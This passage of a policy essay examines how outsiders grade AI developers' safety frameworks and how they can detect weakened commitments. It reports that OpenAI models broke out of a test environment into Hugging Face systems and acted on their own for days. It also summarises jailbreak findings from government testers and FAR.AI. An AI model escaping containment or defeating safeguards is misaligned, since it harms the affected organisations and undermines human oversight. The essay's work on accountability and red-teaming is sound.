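OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a later version. Since May 2026, it has also had a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, that explains how it meets its legal duties. This has made the legal argument harder to repeat, perhaps unintentionally, because a prosecutor in a similar dispute might first have to show that the broken promise was in a document SB 53 makes binding.

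### The question OpenAI did not answer in July

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders soon asked whether this meant a model had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, both thought it looked as if one had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific question, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

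Johnston acknowledged that one of the two tests for the Critical threshold is open to dispute. That test requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind. The critics have a better case under the other test, a novel attack on a well-defended target, because it has no such wording. But someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was novel.

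OpenAI later gave a partial answer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra, which had no part in the break-in, as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that designation to the unreleased model from July. Neither announcement explained why the attack did not meet the Critical threshold.

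The break-in also reopened February's argument about internal safeguards. The two models reportedly worked by themselves for days, which would seem to satisfy the extra condition OpenAI had read into its rule. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could have replied that a cybersecurity test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", another phrase the framework doesn't define. That reading would be defensible, but under it the rule would not cover a situation in which a misaligned model had just done damage.

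*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who apply the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A grader should leave the matter out unless better evidence appears.

### What OpenAI halted for Astra

A Critical rating halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it could do that just by writing a document. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Together, the rules seem to mean that OpenAI must stop, decide what protection is necessary and have it working before it continues.

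OpenAI described its actions in three announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or restarted | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the break-in | Paused research work in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, and paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Some work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that did meet them |
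| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run and a significant number of other Astra and cyber tasks on hold | Smaller-scale training and testing |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Smaller runs that met the new requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and continued to hold back some small experimental runs | Preparations for release |

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. If the duty to halt began on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted the large run, OpenAI probably did not have to halt, provided those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. If the duty began on 7 August, the case for a breach is stronger, because some development of Astra continued. OpenAI would then have specified the missing standard within 11 days, if the new requirements count as one.

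The earlier date fits OpenAI's past practice better. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical abilities. In February, it had applied the safeguards for a High model to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the same degree of doubt. A grader who expected consistency would use the August date and conclude that OpenAI slowed Astra's development but didn't halt it.

That would be a harsh verdict on fairly cautious behaviour. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed Astra's release by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is substantial. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models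 over cyber risks. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment that February. Still, the spokesperson's explanation matters for a compliance verdict, because the two-week pause was a response to the accident and OpenAI might have done the same without any halt rule.

OpenAI also designated Astra without first updating its framework, though it had written there in April 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. This wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had written "we expect to" and not "we will". But the omission left a gap in the rubric, which includes two pages of security practices for High models and nothing comparable for Critical ones.

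OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework yet. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was working on it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists its posts from 7 October to 9 November, which include a new version of its rules for model behaviour but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release.

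Meanwhile, Astra has gone on sale, so OpenAI's first Critical model apparently reached customers before the company published the standard such a model has to meet. OpenAI may have a demanding internal standard, but outsiders can't use it to grade the release.

### Commitments that weaken between versions

When a company reinterprets a commitment, critics can still argue from the original text, but a revision replaces that text, and readers may not notice what was removed. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them.

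xAI's framework is their clearest example. The company first published a draft with specific capability thresholds, then left them out of the final version in August 2025. A threshold gives outsiders something to check, because it links a test result to a duty. Without it, xAI can test a model, publish the score and decide afterwards whether the score calls for action.

xAI may have had a good reason for the removal. Companies publish drafts to find mistakes, and xAI may have decided that the tests were unreliable or that its models would soon exceed the limits without becoming dangerous. If so, it could have said so and proposed better thresholds. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to set thresholds and to give public reasons when they change their approach. The removal justifies a lower score for specificity whatever xAI's motive was, but it doesn't prove that xAI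 broke a binding promise, because the document was a draft.

Even the extent of the loss depends on the grader. In its survey of the twelve frameworks, METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. METR recorded whether a framework contained thresholds of any kind, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked at how specific they were. A yes-or-no indicator can therefore miss a weakening if something that looks like a threshold remains.

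A list of changes helps only if it is complete. When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025, it published a log of twelve changes. One was that OpenAI would no longer treat persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a risk under the framework. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Critics who dislike the decision therefore know about it and can dispute OpenAI's reason.

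Another change is missing from the log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). Under a footnote in the new text, a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the version's abilities have increased significantly.

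The policy may be reasonable, since small adjustments to a weak model rarely make it dangerous, and testing every version would take staff away from stronger models. But a reader who relied on the log would have missed the change, so a grader has to compare the two versions rather than trust the company's summary. Anyone could make that comparison, and there is no evidence that OpenAI hid the change deliberately.

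### Promises that are hard to break

A developer doesn't need to reinterpret or revise a commitment that already lets it do what it likes. Besides the discretionary language in most frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. They accept that leaving safeguards until later may be practical when nobody knows what the best ones will be, but conclude that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own planning than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

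In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to work with independent testers if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". An outsider could hardly ever prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, because that would require showing that OpenAI decided testing was warranted, found a suitable tester, concluded that the test was feasible and then refused to go ahead.

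OpenAI did much more than this wording required. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex to American and British government testers, Irregular and the safety organisation Apollo Research. After about ten hours, the British team found a general method for getting past the safeguards, and OpenAI published the result. A rater who graded only the framework would have marked OpenAI down for a vague promise and missed the useful testing. Still, the loose wording would let OpenAI stop such testing next year without breaking its word, though it isn't proof of bad conduct.

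Numerical thresholds can reduce this freedom. The Future of Life Institute's latest index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. But a threshold is only as reliable as the test it is based on. OpenAI sets numerical pass marks for its three cyber tests, and treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. This is reasonable, because none of the tests includes a realistic, well-defended target. The final rating therefore still depends on the judgement of OpenAI, which also designed the tests.

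Some developers also measure their risk relative to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues worry that this could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards. Suppose a company may release any model that raises the total risk by no more than 10%. If ten companies in turn each raise it by the full 10%, each can truthfully say that it made little difference, but the total risk will have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

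The argument for relative measurement has some merit. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, strict controls on a second model may prevent very little harm and mainly inconvenience honest users. But the baseline moves, and a company that measures itself against the present level of risk never has to ask whether that level is acceptable.

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, a clause that drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune reported. The clause has fairly strict conditions, including a public announcement. A less conspicuous passage, with no such conditions, has the Safety Advisory Group consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Competitors' behaviour can therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI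 invoking the clause. OpenAI mentioned no relaxation of this kind for GPT-5.3-Codex or in its September announcement about Astra, but outsiders can't see how much weight the group gave to rival models.

### Choosing what outsiders see

A grader cannot apply even a precise rule without evidence. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property. The model that took part in the July break-in was unreleased, so the public had no report on its abilities, and the framework did not clearly require one. Outsiders had to argue about the Critical threshold using OpenAI's description of the accident.

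A developer can also mislead by choosing which accurate results to publish. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer runs five independent tests that each have a 30% chance of revealing it. If the developer must publish all five results, the chance that none reveals the ability is 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. If it can choose a single result to publish, the chance that at least one test misses the ability and gives it a reassuring result is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%. None of the evidence here shows that a leading developer has done this deliberately, but a grader who sees only the published test can't rule it out.

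A company may gain by not answering a question when readers can't tell whether it is hiding bad news, has nothing to report or simply objects to the question. If readers instead assumed the worst about every silent company, then in theory any company with even slightly better news would have a reason to answer, and eventually only the worst would stay silent.

The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey took the bottom four places in the summer 2026 index. Perhaps companies with weak practices prefer not to describe them. Reviewers may also have given low grades because they had less evidence, or these companies may publish little of any kind. A ranking of nine companies is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it would be fair to record that a company did not answer but not to treat that as an admission.

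Graders can also punish candour by accident. The strongest point against OpenAI in February came from its own system card, where it admitted that its monitoring checked internal use only after the fact and couldn't reliably prevent harm. OpenAI also disclosed that hired testers had found six methods that defeated one of its filters on every example they tried. If it had left these facts out, its critics would have had a weaker case and the model would have been no safer. A company that sees its rivals lose points for such admissions has a reason to disclose less.

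The opposite problem is that a company can satisfy a checklist by changing its text without changing its practice. On Stelling and colleagues' rubric, a company with the median score of 18% could roughly triple its score just by copying the best provision on each criterion from its peers. A rater who read only the framework wouldn't know if the company then ignored those provisions.

xAI comes closest to a documented case, since it promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. That proves a gap between text and practice. It doesn't prove that xAI wrote the promise to impress a grader. Someone would need internal messages or a former employee's testimony to show that, and no such evidence has come out about any of the twelve frameworks. A copied provision can also do some good later, because employees can cite it in an argument with their managers, and under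 SB 53 a false promise can become expensive.

### Why rewarding visible work can reduce hidden work

A scorecard can do harm even if every developer is honest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how this happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, for example, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the test doesn't measure.

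The following simplified version leaves out the uncertainty and attitudes to risk in Holmström and Milgrom's model. A developer puts effort v into visible safety work, such as its framework and published tests, and effort h into hidden work, such as securing its research computers. Its staff have their own reasons for doing both, worth m per unit of effort. A scorecard adds a reward of b for each unit of visible work. The developer chooses v and h to maximise

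(m + b)v + mh − ½v² − ½h² − kvh.

The last three terms are the cost of the effort. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If k is positive, they compete for the same people and attention, so doing more of one makes the other more costly. The developer's best choice, as long as neither amount falls below zero, is

- v = (m + b − km) / (1 − k²)
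- h = (m − k(m + b)) / (1 − k²).

A larger reward b always increases visible work. It reduces hidden work whenever k is positive. With m = 6 and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for visible work (b) | Visible work (v) | Hidden work (h) | Public benefit if both are equally valuable | Public benefit if hidden work is three times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
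| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Total effort rises from 8 to 12, so the developer could truthfully say that it was working harder on safety than before. Whether the public gains depends on the value of the hidden work it gave up. In general, a stronger reward does harm if a unit of hidden work is worth more than 1/k times as much as a unit of visible work, or more than twice as much in this example.

The effect reverses if the two kinds of work support each other. With k = −0.5, a reward of 3 would raise hidden work from 12 to 14. In Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, a public commitment won cooperation for work on jailbreaks, which suggests a negative k. He also feared that the commitment had displaced general security work, which suggests a positive k. Nobody has measured k for an AI company, and it probably differs between tasks.

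OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that a company can do well on the safety work outsiders see while leaving gaps in the work they don't. In its summer index, which used evidence collected up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute praised the company for strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. A scorecard based on public documents offered the company no credit for closing that gap before July, because nobody outside could see it. The gap doesn't prove that good grades drew effort away from monitoring, since OpenAI may have overlooked it for unrelated reasons.

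## How to design an assessment that developers cannot quietly shape

An assessor can't stop a developer from rewriting its framework or choosing what to publish, but it can design the assessment so that outsiders can see when this happens and how much it changed the grade.

Cedar is a hypothetical developer. In January, its safety framework includes the sentence "we will pause if safeguards are inadequate". On 1 June, Cedar replaces this with "we may consider pausing". On 15 June, its own tests show that the safeguards on a new model are inadequate. Its managers discuss a pause, decide against it and continue training. In July, an outside grader could judge Cedar's conduct in three ways.

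| Yardstick | Verdict on Cedar's conduct | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The current framework | Complied | That Cedar had a stricter rule two weeks before it needed one |
| The January framework | Would have failed | Whether Cedar had a good reason to change the rule |
| An outside criterion: a developer must stop work on a model while its safeguards are inadequate | Inadequate | That Cedar ever promised anything better |

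A grader who downloads the current framework in July will give Cedar full marks. A grader who uses the outside criterion will catch the bad decision, but would give the same verdict to a company that had never promised to pause. To see that Cedar retreated from its promise, a grader has to compare the current framework with the earlier one.

### Saving old versions and scoring both

To make that comparison, the grader has to save every version of a framework as it appears and score the developer's conduct against both the old text and the new one. The grader should judge compliance by the text in force on the day of the conduct. Cedar was entitled to revise its framework and did so before the test result, so the January verdict should read "would have failed", not "broke its promise". If the result had come on 25 May, Cedar would have been in breach for a week, and a later revision would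 not have changed that.

Assessors can also score a framework again when its developer revises it. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and the researchers re-scored the affected criteria by the same method. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications, and it lost points on three criteria. Google DeepMind also lost points when it replaced three named internal councils involved in governance with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

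The date an assessment starts can greatly affect what it finds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between its draft framework and the final one. Stelling and colleagues note that the model's cyber abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, which xAI later dropped. A grader who started in September would have found none of those thresholds in the final framework. Exceeding a draft's thresholds isn't a breach, but readers should know about it.

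Double scoring takes little extra work, because the grader only rescores the criteria that changed. The best objection is that it shames companies for fixing bad rules, which was Karnofsky's worry about Anthropic. The grader can reduce this risk by printing both results beside the company's reason for the change and deducting nothing for the change itself. The grader should also keep one early version as a permanent baseline. Otherwise, a company could weaken "will" to "will normally", then "may", then "may consider", with only a small drop in score each time.

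### Change logs that list every change

Outsiders can't rely on developers to point out what they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of frameworks from seven companies. For eight of the twelve revisions studied, the company published some account of what it changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and for 64% of them a reader of the company's account could not have learned what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account didn't even mention the general subject.

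By the stricter test, companies also failed to identify more of the changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than of those that strengthened one (52%). Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe new features. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes.

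Anthropic wrote at length about why it loosened its commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, but Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that readers could not identify 58 of them from the company's account. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest revision.

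California requires a justification when a developer materially changes its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a log of how and why it changed. Zhu argues that a general statement can satisfy both requirements. The alternative is a dated entry for every material change, giving the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment. Cedar's 1 June entry would have to record two changes, because the new sentence weakened "will" to "may consider" and dropped the condition about inadequate safeguards.

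This would take a company's lawyers perhaps a few days per revision. The more serious problem is that a company could bury one important entry among eighty trivial ones. Requiring it to label each change as stronger, weaker or neutral would help, because readers could go straight to the changes marked weaker, and critics could easily disprove a false label. Graders should still keep their own copies, because Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed one under the same web address or version label. Two of those changes were material.

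### When the rubric changes

Raters also revise their rubrics, which can make it look as if the companies have changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. But the researchers had kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and written 55 new ones, some deliberately stricter. They had also added companies and collected the evidence themselves for six that did not submit reports.

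Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. But the two averages can't show how much of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less and how much came from changes to the rubric.

When a rubric changes, scoring the same companies under both the old and new versions for one year would separate the effect of the new rubric from changes in the companies' disclosure. Suppose a company got 60 last year, and this year gets 55 on the old rubric and 40 on the new one. The change in its disclosure accounts for 5 points of the fall, and the new rubric accounts for the other 15. Scoring under both rubrics roughly doubles the work for that year, which is a good reason not to rewrite a rubric often.

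### Fixing the rubric and dividing the work

Graders who write criteria after seeing the evidence can favour a company without meaning to. If they know that Cedar's managers held a meeting about pausing, they may decide that a serious discussion deserves half marks. Graders should therefore publish the criteria, scale, weights and rules for missing evidence before collecting any evidence. Wan and colleagues had outside experts review their indicators first, whereas Wang and colleagues made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up.

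Some ambiguities only appear when people use a rubric. Zhu's first coding rules left six questions open, which Zhu settled after a first pass through the data. A rater can deal with most such ambiguities by trying the rubric on old frameworks before freezing it. However, a frozen rubric may miss something new. If a major accident reveals a risk that no indicator covers, the rater can describe it in a separate, unscored section and add an indicator in the next edition.

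It also helps if different people write the criteria, gather the evidence and judge it. The writers would define in advance what counts as a pause. A second group would assemble Cedar's two texts, the test result and the training dates. The judges would receive this file without the company's name and couldn't change the criteria to fit the evidence. This makes it harder for a rater's general opinion of a company to influence every score, or for an adviser to reward its own advice.

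The Future of Life Institute does part of this by having outside reviewers assign the grades. Zhu's study did less, since Zhu both designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, as Zhu acknowledges in the paper.

Separate teams are slower and more expensive, and few people know the subject well enough to staff them. The group that gathers evidence could also influence the judges by leaving out some of it. Letting companies and their critics add documents to the file would reduce that risk but make the file longer.

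### A stated rule for silence

Suppose Cedar never publishes its test result. Its January promise applied only if the safeguards were inadequate, so the grader can't tell whether Cedar would have failed. Giving Cedar a pass would reward its secrecy, but the grader doesn't know enough to give it a fail.

The rubric should have separate codes for "met", "not met", "not disclosed" and "not applicable". The rater can then publish a range instead of a single score. A company that passes 12 of 30 indicators, fails 3 and discloses nothing about the other 15 would score between 40%, if it meets none of those 15, and 90%, if it meets them all. It can narrow the range by publishing more, and withdrawing the information about its three failures wouldn't raise the lower figure.

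In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, a protocol for comparing governments' AI policies, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) record what they searched for, what evidence was missing and the date they stopped looking. Readers can then tell whether a fact was undisclosed or the graders never looked for it.

Developers sometimes have a good reason for not disclosing information. Wan and colleagues generally gave a developer credit if it explained that another firm held the information and named that firm. For secrets such as how a developer secures its model weights, an auditor could check the facts in private and publish only the result.

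Ranges are awkward for journalists, who want one number. If the rater has to produce a ranking, it could use the lower figure for matters that a company promised to disclose and leave the rest out. That would be harsh on a company that kept its promises but forgot to publish the proof, though the company could easily fix this.

### Testing whether graders agree

Before relying on a rubric, a rater should have at least two people apply it separately and compare their scores before they discuss them. Once they have talked, their agreement says little about the rubric. Cohen's kappa corrects the result for the agreement that chance would produce:

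kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each pass half of 100 indicators. By chance, both would pass an indicator 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both would fail it another 25% of the time, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, then

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

The graders achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. On a widely used scale, that score of 0.60 falls just short of "substantial", which starts at 0.61. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that researchers devised this scale for the behavioural sciences and that it has no special authority in AI evaluation. It proposes a minimum of 0.70 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for scoring safety and risk. By that standard, graders who agree on 80% of such indicators aren't reliable enough.

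High raw agreement can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In one of Zhu's checks, two sets of codes agreed 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. About 93% of the items were material, so two coders who each said "material" that often at random would have agreed on about 87% of items (0.93² + 0.07²), which left little room to do better than chance. A rater should publish the raw agreement, the chance-corrected figure and the share of passes together.

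For letter grades, weighted kappa counts a B versus a C as a smaller disagreement than an A versus an F. Calculating agreement separately for each indicator also helps the rater see which criteria to rewrite. Graders might often disagree about "adequate safeguards", for example, but seldom about "names a risk officer".

Clearer wording won't settle every disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and did so consistently, because they held different clinical principles. Their average score might represent a view that none of them held. Published assessments should therefore include each reviewer's grades, without names if reviewers want privacy.

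Graders can also agree and be wrong. When Zhu ran the same language model three times, the runs agreed with one another at 0.86 on whether companies had announced their changes, but they initially agreed with Zhu's own codes at only about 0.70. All three runs applied the same interpretation of one rule, which differed from Zhu's. High agreement among similar graders shows that they are consistent, but checking whether they are right requires outside evidence.

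### Publishing scores, weights and corrections

A total score can hide an important change. Suppose a rubric has 65 criteria of equal weight, and Cedar's new wording lowers its score on pausing from 75% to 25%. Its total falls by 50 / 65 ≈ 0.8 points, which most readers would ignore. Publishing the score for every criterion makes the drop obvious.

A rater should also show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. The following ranges come from doubling the weight of each of the four dimensions in turn, using the dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues published. They are approximate because those scores are rounded.

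| Company | Rank with equal weights | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–6 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 5–8 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6–9 |

G42's third place doesn't depend on the choice of weights, but Microsoft's sixth place does, so it means very little. Recalculating the ranking with different weights takes minutes once the scores are public. The main objection to publishing weights is that companies will work on whatever earns the most points. That is a problem only if the points reward the wrong things, and critics couldn't find out whether they do if the weights were hidden.

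Companies should be able to correct errors before publication, because they know facts that graders miss. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their scores so they could dispute them. For the second, companies submitted their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Companies can also use private corrections to lobby the rater. The rater should set a deadline, accept only evidence, and publish each request with its reply. Cedar might argue that "may consider" only clarified what it had always meant, and readers could then judge that claim themselves. This process still favours companies with staff to spare. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher.

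### Money and other loyalties

A rater should take no money from the companies it grades, because depending on them gives it a reason to be lenient, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. It also should not grade a framework it helped write. A waiting period of, say, two years would stop an adviser from becoming a grader straight away. Staff who leave for a graded company are a related problem. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, finished all the scores before he started and had a colleague review his work.

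Strict rules about money shrink an already small pool of experts and leave raters dependent on donors, who may have their own views. Such rules also miss other loyalties. Sneha Revanur, one of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, founded and leads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own cybersecurity rule. The institute discloses her role, and nothing suggests that it affected her grades. But her grades are confidential, so outsiders can't compare her marks for OpenAI with other reviewers'. Excluding everyone who has taken a public position would leave few people who know the subject, so it is better to publish each reviewer's grades.

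### Checks that developers can't prepare for

A developer that knows every indicator in advance can prepare good answers and neglect whatever the indicators don't cover. To limit this, a rater could rotate some indicators each year or withhold some until the assessment is over. But companies can't follow a rule they haven't seen, and readers can't track progress if the indicators keep changing.

The best compromise is to publish the criteria but keep the sample secret. An auditor could announce that it will examine decisions about pausing, without saying which ones. If Cedar makes ten such decisions in a year and one is bad, an auditor that picks three at random has a 30% chance of finding it. If five are bad, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8) ≈ 92%. Random checks are much better at exposing repeated bad decisions than a single one.

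An assessment that developers cannot quietly shape requires access to internal records. A rater that works from public documents can only rotate its questions. It should keep most of them fixed and report results on the rotating ones separately, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new question for a decline in a developer's performance.

### Testing the safeguards themselves

An outsider can sometimes test a model directly and ignore what its developer promised. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), published on 29 July, compares how well four models resist misuse. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past each model's safeguards. An attack counted if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

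Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one that worked would cost more than $14,000. Finding a successful attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 per model.

These results are a useful check on grades based on documents. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, Google DeepMind finished close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI. On the leaderboard, Google's model was in the weaker pair, with xAI's. The two results are compatible because the index covers much more than resistance to misuse. But a reader who took Google DeepMind's C as a measure of how well its safeguards work would have been badly misled.

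A developer can't improve its result by changing "may" to "will". It could still strengthen its model against only the published tests, though FAR.AI made this harder by deliberately holding some attacks back. The developer could also make the model refuse almost every question about biology, so a rater should test whether the model still answers legitimate ones.

The leaderboard has other limits, several of which FAR.AI states itself. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, so it can't show which of the two leading models is safer. The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and a skilled attacker could find more weaknesses. The tests also don't assess whether a model might act against its developer, or whether the developer protects the model's weights from theft.

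FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, based on defences that other developers already use, so a company can't easily call it impractical. But a standard based on current practice may be too low if the whole industry is careless. FAR.AI therefore treats failing the standard as informative but doesn't certify models that pass.

In Cedar's case, a test like this could supply the fact the January promise depended on. If outsiders broke the new model's safeguards with few resources, Cedar would struggle to call them adequate, even if it had kept its own test results secret. The test couldn't show whether Cedar had promised to pause, so the grader would still need the old framework.

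### One rubric or several

A single rubric would make companies easier to compare, and the whole field could help improve it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Without an agreed method, each company can describe its safeguards in whatever terms suit it.

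However, a single rubric is also easier to game than several. Suppose a company can gain 10 points on any rubric with a week of cosmetic editing. If it were graded on four rubrics that reward different wording, it would need four weeks to gain 10 points on each, and some of the edits might conflict.

The protection from using several rubrics depends on how people read the grades. Several rubrics are harder to game than one if customers and officials look at every grade, or at the lowest. But if Cedar can advertise its best result and nobody looks at the others, four rubrics are easier to game than one, because Cedar can choose the most favourable. In Rudkin's model of investment funds, competing funds can all tilt toward the same rater if the investors they compete for share a preference for it. Likewise, having four rival AI scorecards would offer little protection if every newspaper quoted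 the same one.

Competing assessors also have to use different indicators. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute use largely the same ones for safety frameworks, so wording that scores well with one will probably score well with the other. But assessors can also differ too much. ESG raters measure the same facts differently, which leaves companies unsure what to improve.

The assessment that is hardest to game would probably combine one shared record of facts with several independent judgements. The raters would share an archive of frameworks, a dated list of changes and a set of test results, but choose their own criteria and weights. They could then disagree about whether Cedar was right to keep training, but not about what it had promised in January or when it changed the wording. The shared record would need its own checks, because an error in it would affect every grade.
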